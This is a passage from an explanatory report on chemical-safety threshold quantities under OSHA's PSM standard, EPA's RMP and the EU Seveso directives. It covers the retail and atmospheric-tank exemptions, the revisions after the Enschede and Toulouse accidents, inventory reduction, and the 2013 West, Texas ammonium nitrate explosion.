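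In October 2009 a gasoline tank overflowed in a similar way at a depot in Bayamón, Puerto Rico. The explosion and fires damaged 17 of the depot's 48 tanks and many nearby homes, but again nobody died. OSHA's exemption covered the gasoline, and EPA's treatment of gasoline also kept it out of the RMP.

These accidents undermine the assumption that a liquid stored below its boiling point cannot quickly form a large vapor cloud. They are weaker evidence that ending the exemption would have prevented the explosion in Puerto Rico, because Buncefield exploded despite being an upper-tier Seveso site.

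OSHA has considered reversing the effect of Meer, and the safety consultancy SAFTENG has reposted an OSHA paper on the subject, *OSHA's impact statement on Clarifying Atmospheric Storage Tank Exemption*. But the text of the exemption has not changed.

### Retailers and the 50 percent test

OSHA also exempted "retail facilities" from the PSM standard in 1992, without defining the term. It reasoned that shops keep chemicals in small packages and containers, which makes a large release unlikely, and gave gasoline stations as an example. Four months later it told the Fertilizer Institute, an industry association, that a business was a retail facility if more than half of its income came from direct sales to end users.

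This test depends on who buys the chemical, not on how much of it the seller keeps. A farmer who buys ammonia by the tankload is an end user, so the typical ammonia retailer passed the test while holding 40 times OSHA's threshold. OSHA's reason for the exemption did not apply to such a business, but the test stayed in use for 23 years.

In April 2013 an explosion at a fertilizer company in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The company stored ammonia for sale to farmers and had been exempt as a retailer. President Obama ordered the Labor Department to review the exemption, and in July 2015 OSHA issued a memorandum replacing the 50 percent test with the Commerce Department's definition of retail trade, which covers businesses that sell goods in small quantities to the general public. OSHA estimated that the change would bring up to 4,800 more sites under the standard.

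OSHA's better argument for the change was that the 50 percent test had contradicted the agency's original intention. Bulk ammonia is dangerous whether the buyer is a farmer or another dealer. The accident was a weaker reason, because ammonium nitrate exploded, not ammonia.

The Agricultural Retailers Association, the Fertilizer Institute and several businesses sued. According to *Agriculture Industry Pushes to Vacate PSM Retail Revision* (Dabbs, 2016), they argued that OSHA had changed the standard itself and so should have followed the full rulemaking procedure. A steelworkers' union supported OSHA. *Ruling Prevents Adverse Economic Impact on Farmers and Consumers* (2016), by the law firm Gallagher & Kennedy, claimed that the memorandum could have put more than 3,800 farm retailers at risk of shutting down.

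*OSHA Warning*, an analysis by the law firm Arent Fox, put the cost of the memorandum at more than $100 million for about 4,800 sites. That is about $21,000 per site, which would burden small dealers but seems too little to close most of them.

The court set the memorandum aside in September 2016. Srinivasan (2016), in *Agricultural Retailers Ass'n v. United States Department of Labor*, explained that a measure is a safety standard if it corrects a particular hazard, and a regulation if it helps the agency find violations or gather information. By narrowing the exemption, OSHA had imposed new safety duties on thousands of sites to reduce a known risk. The memorandum was therefore a standard, and the law required OSHA to publish a proposal and take comments before issuing it.

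The court did not decide whether farm dealers should be exempt, and it left OSHA free to narrow the exemption through the proper procedure. OSHA had introduced the 50 percent test by letter, but it could not end the exemption for thousands of dealers as informally.

The case also affected EPA's program, because any process under the PSM standard goes into Program 3. *EPA Policy on OSHA Reinterpretation of PSM Retail Exemption* (Matthiessen, 2015) set out how EPA would treat the newly covered sites. According to Quarles' *Recent OSHA PSM Decision Places the EPA's RMP Rule on Shaky Ground*, EPA had relied on the memorandum in its March 2016 proposal to strengthen the RMP and expected the 4,800 sites to face stricter duties. After the ruling, ammonia dealers stayed in Program 2.

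### The retail exemption since 2016

OSHA had begun to prepare a formal rule before it lost the case. In its *28(j) Letter* of May 2016, the Department of Labor told the court that OSHA had started consulting small businesses about a revision of the whole PSM standard, which might include the narrower definition of retail. The revision has made little progress. J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025) reports that OSHA moved it to its list of long-term actions. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* still lists it there, which means OSHA expects to take no action on it within 12 months.

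In the meantime, OSHA has given farm dealers much of what they wanted. Galassi (2018), in *Process Safety Management Retail Exemption Enforcement Policy*, told inspectors not to issue PSM citations to farm-supply wholesalers or two related groups of wholesalers. Galassi noted that OSHA's separate standard for storing and handling ammonia still applied to them and dealt with similar hazards. That standard sets requirements for equipment such as tanks, valves and hoses, but does not require the hazard analysis central to the PSM standard.

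An enforcement policy is less secure than a rule because OSHA can change it. In 2018 the Agricultural Retailers Association tried to have the exemption written into the Farm Bill, the law that sets US farm policy. According to OSHA Law Blog's *PSM Retail Exemption in Farm Bill May Fall Victim to Politics* (2018), the House rejected the bill's first version by 213 votes to 198 after disputes over food stamps and immigration. In July 2025 the standard still exempted retail facilities without defining them.

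For other businesses, Galassi told inspectors to use their discretion and quoted OSHA's 1992 explanation about small packages. It is unclear whether the 50 percent test still applies to them. National Law Review's *Recent OSHA Enforcement Regarding Retail Facility Exemption Process Safety* describes a 2021 case in which OSHA cited a company in Houston and claimed to have revoked the test in 2015. The claim was weak because the court had set aside the memorandum that revoked the test. OSHA also argued that the company had to prove that a large release was unlikely. The company did so with an expert's help, and OSHA withdrew the citations, so no judge ruled on the test.

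State rules can also be stricter. Oregon OSHA does not treat farm-supply wholesalers with at least 10,000 lb of ammonia as retailers, so a dealer in Oregon must run the full PSM program while a dealer with the same stock in Iowa does not.

EPA uses its own definition of a retail facility, taken from the 1999 act, but only for fuels. Its February 2026 notice proposes amending that definition as part of an effort to bring the RMP closer to OSHA's standard.

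## Changes to Seveso after Baia Mare, Enschede and Toulouse, since 2000

The EU has revised the Seveso threshold quantities twice since 2000. The 2003 revision followed three accidents in 20 months, and the 2012 revision, Seveso III, followed new rules for labeling chemicals. Both times, officials relied mainly on expert judgment and on estimates of how many sites each option would cover, and did little new calculation of how much of a substance can cause a major accident.

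### Baia Mare and the exclusion of mines

In January 2000 a dam burst at a tailings pond in Baia Mare, Romania, and cyanide flowed into the Tisza river and then the Danube. Tailings are the wet waste left after a plant extracts metal from ore. A similar dam failure at Aznalcóllar, Spain, had polluted the area around the Doñana National Park in 1998.

Romania was not yet in the EU, but Seveso II did not clearly cover such ponds inside the EU either. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2001)624* (2001), the directive excluded both mining and waste landfills. Regardless of how much cyanide it held, a pond could fall under the mining exclusion if it belonged to the mine, or under the landfill exclusion if it stood miles away and counted as a separate establishment.

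During the consultation, some commenters asked the Commission to limit the change to metal ores, because both accidents had happened at metal mines. The Commission refused, arguing that extending safety law one accident at a time contradicted the precautionary principle. But it limited its own proposal to chemical and thermal processing, while the European Parliament (2003) wanted to include all mineral processing that used listed substances. The final amendment, the European Union's *Directive 2003/105/EC* (2003), kept the Commission's limit on processing and extended the rules to working tailings ponds that contain listed substances.

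These changes widened the scope of the directive without altering any threshold quantity, and thresholds work awkwardly for ponds. Operators count either all of a mixture or none of it, so a small difference in cyanide concentration could determine whether a pond with 100,000 tonnes of liquid holds 500 times an upper-tier quantity of 200 tonnes or falls outside the directive.

### Enschede and the classification of fireworks

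On 13 May 2000 a series of explosions at S.E. Fireworks in the Dutch city of Enschede killed 22 people and injured almost 1,000. They badly damaged the surrounding homes and a brewery with a large ammonia refrigeration system. The company had a license for a large amount of fireworks, yet officials could conclude that Seveso II did not apply to it.

Part of the problem was how the directive classified explosives. It assigned them to one of two pairs of threshold quantities, 10 and 50 tonnes or 50 and 200 tonnes, based on risk phrases, the standard warnings on EU chemical labels. These phrases describe how easily a substance ignites, not how much damage it does. All fireworks, from sparklers to large display shells, had the higher thresholds.

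The directive also did not make clear whether an operator should count the whole firework or only the explosive inside it. A warehouse with 60 tonnes of display fireworks, a fifth of which was explosive, would exceed the lower-tier quantity of 50 tonnes if the operator counted whole fireworks, but not if the operator counted only the 12 tonnes of explosive.

The amendment replaced the risk phrases with the United Nations classes for transporting explosives, which describe what happens when a load goes off. Division 1.4 covers loads that mainly burn, including most consumer fireworks. It kept the thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes, and all other divisions got 10 and 50. If the operator does not know the explosive content, the whole weight counts. The warehouse in the example would now be in the lower tier with 12 tonnes of explosive, or in the upper tier if the operator did not know the content.

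The EU kept the two pairs of quantities and moved the more dangerous fireworks into the stricter pair. Experts at a seminar had recommended a third pair, 5 and 20 tonnes, for the most dangerous explosives. The Commission dropped the third pair after discussions with industry and a review of the member states' impact assessments. Its memorandum contains no calculation for any of these figures, which is consistent with Wood's account that the change was based largely on expert judgment.

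A better threshold might not have prevented the Enschede disaster. A Dutch inquiry questioned whether the company had followed its license and whether the authorities had enforced it. National law could also have filled the gap. Six member states, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom, already regulated fireworks sites well beyond what Seveso II required, but the Netherlands was not among them.

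### Toulouse and ammonium nitrate

On 21 September 2001 an explosion of ammonium nitrate at the AZF fertilizer plant in Toulouse, France, killed about 30 people. Ammonium nitrate is a common fertilizer and an ingredient of industrial explosives. It is usually stable, but contamination makes it more likely to detonate.

Seveso II fully covered the AZF plant, and the Commission did not want to delay the amendments prompted by the other two accidents, so it did not propose immediate changes. But it noted that homes stood close to the sites in both Toulouse and Enschede, a danger that thresholds do not measure. The final amendment asked the Commission and member states to develop guidelines and a database for judging whether a site and its surroundings are compatible.

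The directive's weakness was that its two entries for ammonium nitrate, one for technical grade and one for fertilizer, did not deal separately with "off-specs" material, which manufacturers reject or customers return. After the Toulouse accident, the EU added an entry for this material and for fertilizers that fail a detonation test, with thresholds of 10 and 50 tonnes. These match the thresholds for the more dangerous explosives, and the lower one is 1/125 of the lower threshold for ordinary ammonium nitrate fertilizer.

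A fourth entry covers compound fertilizers that keep decomposing by themselves once heated. Many contain too little ammonium nitrate for the old entries, which started at 28% nitrogen by weight, equivalent to 80% ammonium nitrate. Experts who reviewed the hazard after the accident had recommended removing this minimum and suggested higher thresholds for bagged products, which are harder to contaminate than loose ones. The four entries do not distinguish between bagged and loose products.

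The new entry for rejected material can bring a plant under the directive even if the plant holds very little of it. A manufacturer with 1,000 tonnes of good fertilizer is below the lower-tier quantity of 1,250 tonnes. If it also has 2 tonnes of returned material, the summation rule gives 1,000/1,250 + 2/10 = 1, which puts the plant in the lower tier. The amendment's preamble excludes farms that temporarily keep degraded fertilizer before sending it back, even though the material is equally dangerous there.

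Neither the amendment nor Wood's review gives a calculation for the 10 and 50 tonne thresholds. The simplest explanation is that officials treated this material as an explosive and used the existing thresholds for explosives.

The EU also added two entries for potassium nitrate fertilizers. Wood lists them as a correction for sites the directive had missed, but also records that potassium nitrate had previously counted as an oxidizing substance, with lower-tier and upper-tier quantities of 50 and 200 tonnes. On that basis, the change made the rules less strict, raising the lower-tier quantity 100-fold for granular fertilizers and 25-fold for crystalline ones.

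### Water pollutants, fuels and carcinogens

The 2003 amendment also settled the threshold quantities for substances that harm aquatic life and for carcinogens, which the Council had asked the Commission to study when it adopted Seveso II in 1996.

The working group on aquatic life analyzed past accidents and found that relatively small quantities had often caused severe damage. Petroleum products had been involved in more accidents but did less harm per tonne. The group also estimated how many sites different thresholds would cover. It proposed thresholds of 2,000 and 5,000 tonnes for petroleum products, but the Commission raised these to 2,500 and 25,000 tonnes because of the burden on industry and the authorities.

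The old threshold for carcinogens was 1 kg. The Council had meant to list only those that might cause cancer after a single exposure, but the experts could not confirm that any did. They reasoned that "equivalence of harm" would justify thresholds of about 5 and 20 tonnes, but set them ten times lower, at 0.5 and 2 tonnes, because of public concern and incomplete data. The change removed some hospitals and research institutes from the directive's scope.

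The Commission also decided that solutions containing less than 5% of a listed carcinogen should not count toward the thresholds. The general cut-off was 0.1%, and water treatment plants typically use hydrazine, one of the additions to the list, as a 1% solution. Without the exception, 2 tonnes of this solution, containing only 20 kg of hydrazine, would have put a plant in the upper tier.

The table compares the original quantities with those in the Council of the European Union's directive as amended, in tonnes.

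| Substance | Seveso II in 1996, lower / upper tier | After the 2003 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks in Division 1.4 | 50 / 200 | 50 / 200 |
| More dangerous fireworks | 50 / 200 | 10 / 50 |
| Ammonium nitrate, technical grade | 350 / 2,500 | 350 / 2,500 |
| Ammonium nitrate, fertilizer grade | 1,250 / 5,000 | 1,250 / 5,000 |
| Ammonium nitrate, self-decomposing compound fertilizers | No separate entry | 5,000 / 10,000 |
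| Ammonium nitrate, rejected material or failed detonation test | No separate entry | 10 / 50 |
| Potassium nitrate fertilizer, granular | 50 / 200 (as an oxidizer) | 5,000 / 10,000 |
| Potassium nitrate fertilizer, crystalline | 50 / 200 (as an oxidizer) | 1,250 / 5,000 |
| Substances very toxic to aquatic life | 200 / 500 | 100 / 200 |
| Substances toxic to aquatic life, with long-term effects | 500 / 2,000 | 200 / 500 |
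| Gasoline | 5,000 / 50,000 | 2,500 / 25,000 |
| Listed carcinogens | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.5 / 2 |

### New labels and Seveso III

The EU adopted Seveso III because it was replacing its chemical labels with a worldwide system designed by the United Nations, not in response to an accident. Seveso II defined its hazard categories by the old labels, which would cease to exist on 1 June 2015. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2010) found that accidents with particular substances gave no reason to change the list, although the Buncefield depot had exploded in 2005.

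Most fire and explosion categories had close equivalents in the new system, but the toxic ones did not. The old system had two relevant classes, "very toxic" and "toxic". The new one has Acute Toxic Categories 1, 2 and 3, with different cut-offs and separate tests for swallowing, skin contact and inhalation.

Under the old directive, a poison that kills half the test animals at 10 milligrams per kilogram by mouth was "very toxic", with thresholds of 5 tonnes for the lower tier and 20 tonnes for the upper tier. In the new system it falls into Category 2, with thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes. A site with 20 tonnes would therefore go from the upper tier to outside the directive without any change in its stock. A substance that kills half the animals at 250 milligrams per kilogram was not toxic enough for the old directive, but it falls into the new Category 3. If that category counted, a site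 already holding 50 tonnes would enter the lower tier.

The Commission set up a working group of officials, scientists and industry representatives. Its two aims were to keep the existing level of protection and to avoid any unnecessary and significant extension of the directive (Gyenes, 2011, *Application of GHS Substances Classification Criteria for the Identification of Seveso Establishments*). No simple translation of the toxic classes could achieve both exactly, because the old and new cut-offs differed.

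The options the Commission compared differ in which kinds of Category 3 toxicity count. Their letters come from the impact assessment, which discarded options A and B early.

| Option | Category 3 counts if the substance is toxic by | Sites leaving | Sites entering | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Swallowing, or breathing it as an aerosol or gas | 324 | 131 | −193 |
| D | Any route | 314 | 342 | +28 |
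| E | Breathing | 415 | 10 | −405 |
| E* | Breathing or skin contact | 405 | 221 | −184 |

Under every option, at least 314 of the roughly 10,000 sites would no longer be covered, because all the options replace "very toxic" with Category 1. Poisons that moved from "very toxic" to Category 2 now have a threshold ten times higher, and many sites hold less than that. The estimates count sites without measuring the danger they pose, and the Commission conceded that covering fewer sites could slightly reduce protection.

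Option D would have kept the number of sites closest to the existing figure. It was also the easiest to apply, since every substance in the three categories has the same skull-and-crossbones label, and it would have covered poisons that laboratories had tested only by mouth. The Commission preferred E* because people near an accident are more likely to breathe a poison or get it on their skin than to swallow it. It estimated that D would cost industry about €4.9 million a year and E* about €2.4 million, a difference of about 5% of the €52 million a year that industry already spent on administration under the directive.

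Parliament and the Council chose a narrower rule than the Commission had recommended. Seveso III counts Category 3 substances only if they are toxic when inhaled, or if they are toxic when swallowed and there is not enough evidence to classify their toxicity by inhalation or skin contact. This is close to option E, which the Commission had criticized for ignoring skin contact.

Later figures do not show whether the forecasts were right. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers 2019 to 2022, attributes part of the earlier growth in site numbers to new member states and the change of scope. It is hard to separate those effects from the effect of a few hundred sites entering or leaving because of labels.

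### Exceptions to the new categories

The working group used named entries to cancel some effects of the new classification system. Ammonia had threshold quantities of 50 and 200 tonnes as a toxic gas. The new system also classifies it as a flammable gas, which would have cut them to 10 and 50 tonnes. Hydrogen sulfide's quantities would have risen from 5 and 20 tonnes to 50 and 200. Seveso III lists both substances by name and keeps their old quantities.

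Heavy fuel oil was about to be classified as toxic to aquatic life, with thresholds of 200 and 500 tonnes, which could have brought power stations and cement works under the directive. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) instead grouped it with other petroleum products, at 2,500 and 25,000 tonnes, and Seveso III does the same.

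The Commission chose lower- and upper-tier quantities of 150 and 500 tonnes for flammable aerosols, based on the liquefied petroleum gas in the cans. If the gas makes up about 30% of a can's weight, 150 tonnes of cans contain 45 tonnes of gas, close to the gas's own lower-tier quantity of 50 tonnes. Industry had asked for 1,300 and 5,200 tonnes, which would have removed about 200 warehouses from the directive's scope and saved €3 to €4 million a year.

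The new system removed an exemption for sodium hypochlorite solutions (bleach) below 25%, and an industry survey found that this could bring 200 or more sites under the directive. The Commission preferred to keep the general quantities of 100 and 200 tonnes, but Parliament and the Council set 200 and 500 tonnes for certain weak solutions.

To deal with such cases in future, the Commission had asked for power to exempt substances itself and to add dangerous ones that the categories missed. It also wanted member states to be able to exempt single sites. The final directive contains none of these powers, so although a new label can bring sites under the directive automatically, only new legislation can remove them if the label is correct.

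### Hydrogen, carbon dioxide and batteries

The European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025), a news release on the 2019–2022 figures, reported an average of fewer than 22 major accidents a year and said that sites were operating more safely. This is weak evidence about the thresholds, because safer equipment or lower output during the pandemic could also have reduced accidents. According to SAFTENG's *Seveso Directive Anniversary*, the Commission reaffirmed its commitment to the directive on the 50th anniversary of the Seveso disaster in July 2026 and named cybersecurity and the energy transition as emerging risks.

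The energy transition could affect the thresholds, most clearly for hydrogen. Hydrogen's lower-tier and upper-tier quantities are 5 and 50 tonnes, and in the 2010 review industry worried that these would hold back its use as a fuel. Only seven installations in the EU then used hydrogen as an energy carrier and exceeded a threshold. The Commission considered raising the lower-tier quantity to 10 tonnes, the figure for flammable gases in general, but kept 5. It noted hydrogen's "rich accident history" and expected the question to return if hydrogen filling stations became common.

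If each truck takes 50 kg, 5 tonnes of hydrogen is enough for 100 trucks, so a busy depot could reach the lower tier. A station that sells several fuels could reach it with less hydrogen. With 3 tonnes of hydrogen and 20 tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas, the sum is 3/5 + 20/50 = 1, which puts the station in the lower tier. Raising hydrogen's threshold to 10 tonnes would cut the sum to 0.7 and leave the station outside the directive, although its stock would be just as dangerous.

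The Commission also considered listing carbon dioxide, because some national authorities were concerned about carbon capture and storage, in which operators collect the gas and pump it underground. It concluded that the technology was too new to judge and that a separate directive already regulated underground storage.

Batteries fit Seveso III's categories poorly because the directive has no entry for them, and only its explosives and aerosols categories expressly cover finished products. But the directive also counts dangerous substances that could foreseeably form if an operator loses control of a process or a store, as dioxin did at Seveso. A burning lithium-ion battery can give off hydrogen fluoride, which has a lower-tier quantity of 5 tonnes. If a fire released 100 grams for each kilowatt-hour of capacity, a 50-megawatt-hour battery store would reach that quantity. At 10 grams, the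 store would need a capacity of 500 megawatt-hours. The operator would therefore have to choose an accident scenario to determine whether the directive applied, which fixed quantities normally make unnecessary.

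## Cutting or replacing inventories to stay below a threshold

Operators can take a site out of a safety rule's scope by cutting their stock of a listed substance below the threshold or switching to an unlisted one. A smaller stock limits how severe an accident can be, but it may need more frequent deliveries, and a substitute can have hazards of its own.

### Inherent safety

The idea of making plants safer by holding less goes back to Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI. In a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak," Kletz proposed removing hazards where feasible instead of relying on equipment and procedures to control them (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2012). The explosion at Flixborough prompted the published version of the lecture ("Trevor Kletz," *The Chemical Engineer*). Engineers now call the approach inherently safer design.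 Its methods are using less of a dangerous substance, replacing it, using it under milder conditions, and simplifying the process.

The methyl isocyanate at Bhopal was an intermediate, a chemical that the plant made only to turn into something else. Storing it was convenient but not essential. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, a plant that used the chemical as fast as it was made could have leaked a few kilograms from a broken pipe, instead of about a hundred tons from a tank. Within a year of the disaster, many companies had cut or eliminated such stocks. OSHA and EPA had not yet set their thresholds, so companies more likely made these cuts for fear of another Bhopal than because of American safety rules.

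By Kletz's principle, removing any amount of a dangerous substance reduces the hazard, but it reduces a plant's regulatory duties only if the inventory falls below a threshold. A plant that cuts the chlorine in a process from 20,000 lb to 3,000 lb removes most of the hazard but stays in both American programs, while one that goes from 1,500 lb to 1,400 lb leaves OSHA's program with hardly any change in the hazard.

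OSHA suggested in the guidance attached to its standard that small firms with limited resources could order smaller shipments and keep their stock below the threshold, which it said would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Its later booklet, *Process Safety Management for Small Businesses*, also recommends switching to other materials where practical and notes that small companies are often in populated areas.

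### Sites that left EPA's program

In *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*, Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues (2007) compared the risk management plans that EPA received in 1999–2000 with those of 2004–2005. The number of sites filing fell by 20%, from 15,145 to 12,065. Of the original sites, 2,978 had formally deregistered by the end of 2005, meaning they had told EPA the rule no longer applied to them. Another 1,165 had neither deregistered nor filed again, and some of these may have been breaking the rule.

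EPA began asking for a reason in May 2004, and 1,387 sites gave one. The table shows their answers, with separate columns for the two largest groups.

| What the site reported | All sites | Water and sewage works | Farm suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No longer used any listed substance | 530 (38%) | 214 (56%) | 130 (38%) |
| Cut its stocks below the thresholds | 273 (20%) | 104 (27%) | 28 (8%) |
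| Closed | 383 (28%) | 19 (5%) | 151 (44%) |
| Other | 201 (14%) | 46 (12%) | 34 (10%) |

In all, 803 sites had dropped the listed substances or cut their stocks, 58% of those that gave a reason and 5% of the original filers. If the sites that left before EPA asked had the same mix of reasons, the total would be about 1,700, or 11% of the original filers. This estimate is rough because the earlier group included propane sites that left because of the 1999 fuel exemption.

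The number of sites reporting a substance fell most where a substitute was available. It fell by 28% for chlorine, from 4,437 to 3,193. It fell by 21% for sulfur dioxide, which treatment works use to remove leftover chlorine, and by 15% for anhydrous ammonia. Waterworks can disinfect with bleach or ultraviolet light, but a dealer who sells ammonia as fertilizer has to stock it. This may be why farm suppliers were much more likely to close than to cut their stocks below the threshold.

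Kleindorfer and colleagues attribute much of the decline to owners' wish to avoid regulation. The timing fits, since the number of sites fell by 20% in about five years and then by only another 5% by 2023, to 11,510. But the terrorist attacks of September 2001 happened during those first five years and gave cities a separate reason to get rid of chlorine gas. Mergers also closed some sites. EPA's form recorded what a site had done but not why, so the filings can't show how much each cause contributed.

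The amounts that sites kept after cutting would be better evidence of their motives. If the rule was the main motive, many sites should have ended up just below a threshold, which economists call bunching. Fear of an attack would give a site no reason to stop there. EPA's database cannot show bunching, because sites below the thresholds file nothing and the deregistration form did not cover remaining stock. The inventories that sites file for local emergency planning start at smaller quantities, so they would be a better place to look.

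The average stock rose relative to the thresholds at the 10,446 sites that filed both times, although worst-case distances changed little. Adding tanks would raise the stock without changing the worst-case distance, which depends on a single vessel. Some of the increase may also come from better counting. In interviews in 2003, staff at some sites said they had not known whether to include connected vessels or railroad tank cars in their first filings. The fall in the number of sites therefore does not show that the country held less of these substances.

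### From chlorine gas to bleach at a waterworks

A waterworks that treats 10 million gallons (38 million liters) a day and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per liter uses about 167 lb of chlorine a day, or 61,000 lb a year. The table compares three ways to supply that chlorine, assuming bleach of the usual industrial strength, which provides about 1 lb of chlorine per gallon.

| | 2,000 lb cylinders | 150 lb cylinders | Bleach |
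|---|---|---|---|
| Supply for a year | 30 cylinders | 406 cylinders | 58,000 gallons, or about 13 tanker loads |
| Weight of chemical delivered | 61,000 lb | 61,000 lb | About 580,000 lb |
| Most chlorine gas one container can release | 2,000 lb | 150 lb | None, unless the bleach mixes with an acid |
| Stock that stays below the thresholds | None for OSHA, one cylinder for EPA | 9 cylinders for OSHA, 16 for EPA | Any amount, because neither agency lists bleach |

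Replacing chlorine with bleach removes the danger of a large gas cloud from a ruptured cylinder. Bleach is still corrosive, and it gives off chlorine gas if someone pumps acid into its tank by mistake. It also loses strength in storage, so the works cannot build up a large reserve. A month's supply weighs about 22 tonnes, far below the 100 or 200 tonnes that would bring bleach under Seveso III.

Bleach usually costs more than gas for the same amount of chlorine, and the works must also buy new tanks and pumps. Switching does reduce paperwork. Kleindorfer and colleagues found that preparing a risk management plan took 200 hours at some small companies and nearly 3,000 at some large ones. If a private works spends 200 hours on its plan every five years and 257 hours a year on OSHA's paperwork, the average for that standard, it would save about $15,000 a year at $50 an hour by leaving both programs.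 That is about 24 cents per pound of chlorine. If the extra cost of bleach is higher than that, the works needs another reason to switch, such as lower spending on maintenance and training or concern about its neighbors.

The supply chain also still needs chlorine gas, since manufacturers make bleach by reacting chlorine with caustic soda. A railroad tank car holds about 180,000 lb of chlorine, as much as three such waterworks use in a year. The switch moves the gas from many small sites to a few large ones. This probably reduces the danger if the bleach plant is far from houses and has specialist staff, but could increase it if the plant is in a crowded district. A waterworks can avoid most of this shift by making weak bleach on site from salt and electricity.

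### More deliveries and transfers

The main objection to cutting stocks is that a site needs more deliveries if it uses as much of a substance as before. Each delivery puts a truck on the road and requires workers to connect and disconnect a container. Material on the road does not count toward any of the thresholds, so a site can leave a program while the hazard moves to the highway.

A simple model shows when smaller shipments help. If a site uses U pounds a year in shipments of q pounds, it handles U/q shipments. Suppose each has the same probability p of releasing its whole load, and the harm is k for every pound released. The expected harm from deliveries is then

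(U/q) × p × (k × q) = U × p × k

Smaller shipments reduce the harm from storage without changing the expected harm from deliveries, so the site becomes safer overall.

The result changes if harm does not rise in proportion to quantity. For explosives, halving the size of each shipment raises the expected damage from deliveries by about a quarter, just as splitting a stock in two does. A small leak can also kill the worker at the valve as surely as a large one. At the waterworks, moving from 2,000 lb to 150 lb cylinders would mean about 13 times as many connections. That could be worse for the workers, even though it would protect the neighbors from a large cloud. OSHA's advice could therefore work against the purpose of its standard, which is to protect workers.

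EPA raised a broader objection in February 2026, which it called risk shifting. Replacing a chemical or redesigning a process can introduce hazards that the site's staff do not know well and may not recognize beforehand. EPA supported this with reasoning rather than accident figures. The objection is a good reason to compare the whole process, including deliveries, before and after a change, but it does not justify skipping the comparison.

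### Requirements to consider safer alternatives

Some sites cannot realistically get below a threshold. Many refineries use hydrogen fluoride to make a component of high-octane gasoline, and their units need far more than EPA's threshold of 1,000 lb. Replacing such a unit can cost between $50 million and $900 million, according to estimates EPA collected. The threshold gives these sites little reason to change, so regulators who want them to consider alternatives have to require them to do so.

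New Jersey requires facilities to review inherently safer technologies under its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act program, and Contra Costa County in California has similar rules. EPA asked for comments on such a requirement in 1995 but did not adopt one until 2017. That rule required paper mills, refineries and chemical plants with Program 3 processes to analyze safer technologies and judge whether any inherently safer ones were practicable.

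EPA repealed the requirement in 2019, partly because accident rates in places with similar rules were no lower than the national rate. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey's record could not show whether such rules reduce accidents, because the relevant industries there had only zero to two accidents a year. A state that averages one accident a year would expect ten in a decade but could easily have seven or thirteen by chance, so the effect of a rule that prevented a third of accidents could go unnoticed.

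The 2024 rule brought the analysis back for refineries and chemical plants and went further for three groups of them:

- sites within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant in the program
- refineries that use hydrogen fluoride in this way
- sites that had had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis

These sites must also assess whether inherently safer designs are practicable and put at least one safeguard in place. The safeguard can be an inherently safer design, a passive measure such as a dike or blast wall, or a combination of alarms, automatic controls and procedures that reduces risk as much as a passive measure would.

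EPA's 2026 proposal would drop all of this for existing processes and require only an initial analysis for new Program 3 processes, in any industry. EPA correctly argues that alternatives are easiest to adopt at the design stage. It also argues that the 2024 requirements target the wrong sites, because most accidents with off-site effects from 2014 to 2023 happened elsewhere. But the 662 sites in the three groups made up only 6% of the program and had 91 of the 335 accidents, or 27%, which is about six times the rate per site at the rest. Part of this difference arises because a past accident is one way a site can fall into the groups.

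EPA's argument about cost is stronger. The three duties would cost these sites about $209 million a year, while their accidents cost an average of $278 million a year. The duties would therefore have to prevent at least 75% of the accident costs to match their own cost, and EPA knows of no evidence that they would. The accident figure leaves out some kinds of damage, however, and covers only ten years. Most of the benefit of a rule against catastrophes may come from preventing an accident too rare to appear in such a short record.

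EPA also proposes to collect data on which safer designs companies adopt for new processes and why they reject others. The data would help fill the gap in evidence but would provide little information about existing plants, where changes cost the most.

The 2024 duties remain law, with a deadline of 10 May 2027. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) describes most of the lawsuits over EPA's successive rules as pending but dormant, and expects the next final rule to be challenged in court too. Spencer Fane expected EPA to issue that rule before the end of 2026. If EPA issues it before the deadline, existing refineries and chemical plants may never have to do the analysis.

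## Ammonium nitrate and the West, Texas explosion, 2013–2026

Ammonium nitrate fertilizer has no threshold quantity under either OSHA's PSM standard or EPA's RMP, so an American site can hold any amount of it without becoming subject to either program. On 17 April 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at a farm-supply dealer in the town of West, Texas, and killed 15 people. President Obama ordered federal agencies to improve their rules. EPA has since rewritten parts of its program three times and proposed a fourth rewrite, but neither agency has added ammonium nitrate to its list.

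### The explosion

The main account of the explosion is the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). The board is an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and can recommend new rules but not impose them. According to its report, the company had 40 to 60 US tons (36 to 54 tonnes) of ammonium nitrate in plywood bins inside a wooden building and about 100 more US tons in a railcar outside.

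Callers reported a fire about 20 minutes before the explosion, and volunteer firefighters went to the site. At 7:51 pm about 30 US tons of ammonium nitrate in the building detonated. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people. It overturned the railcar, but the load inside did not detonate.

| Building | Distance from the site | Damage |
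|---|---|---|
| Apartment complex, 22 units | 450 ft (137 m) | Two residents fatally injured; later demolished |
| Nursing home, 145 beds | 500 ft (152 m) | Many residents seriously injured; later demolished |
| Intermediate school | 552 ft (168 m) | Later demolished |
| High school | 1,263 ft (385 m) | Later demolished |
| Middle school | 2,000 ft (610 m) | Serious but repairable |

The Board's summary reports more than 150 damaged buildings outside the site, while *The West Fertilizer Explosion Ten Years Later* (Barab, 2023) reports 500 damaged or destroyed buildings. Barab was a deputy head of OSHA at the time of the explosion. Insured losses came to about $230 million, but the company had only $1 million of insurance.

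The site opened in 1962 among open fields, in a town without zoning. Over the next decades, West built homes, a park and schools closer to it. When the Board published its report, criminal investigators had not determined how the fire started and were still considering faulty wiring, a golf cart's electrical system and arson.

### The rules that applied to the site

The company also sold anhydrous ammonia, and the federal rules treated its two main hazards very differently.

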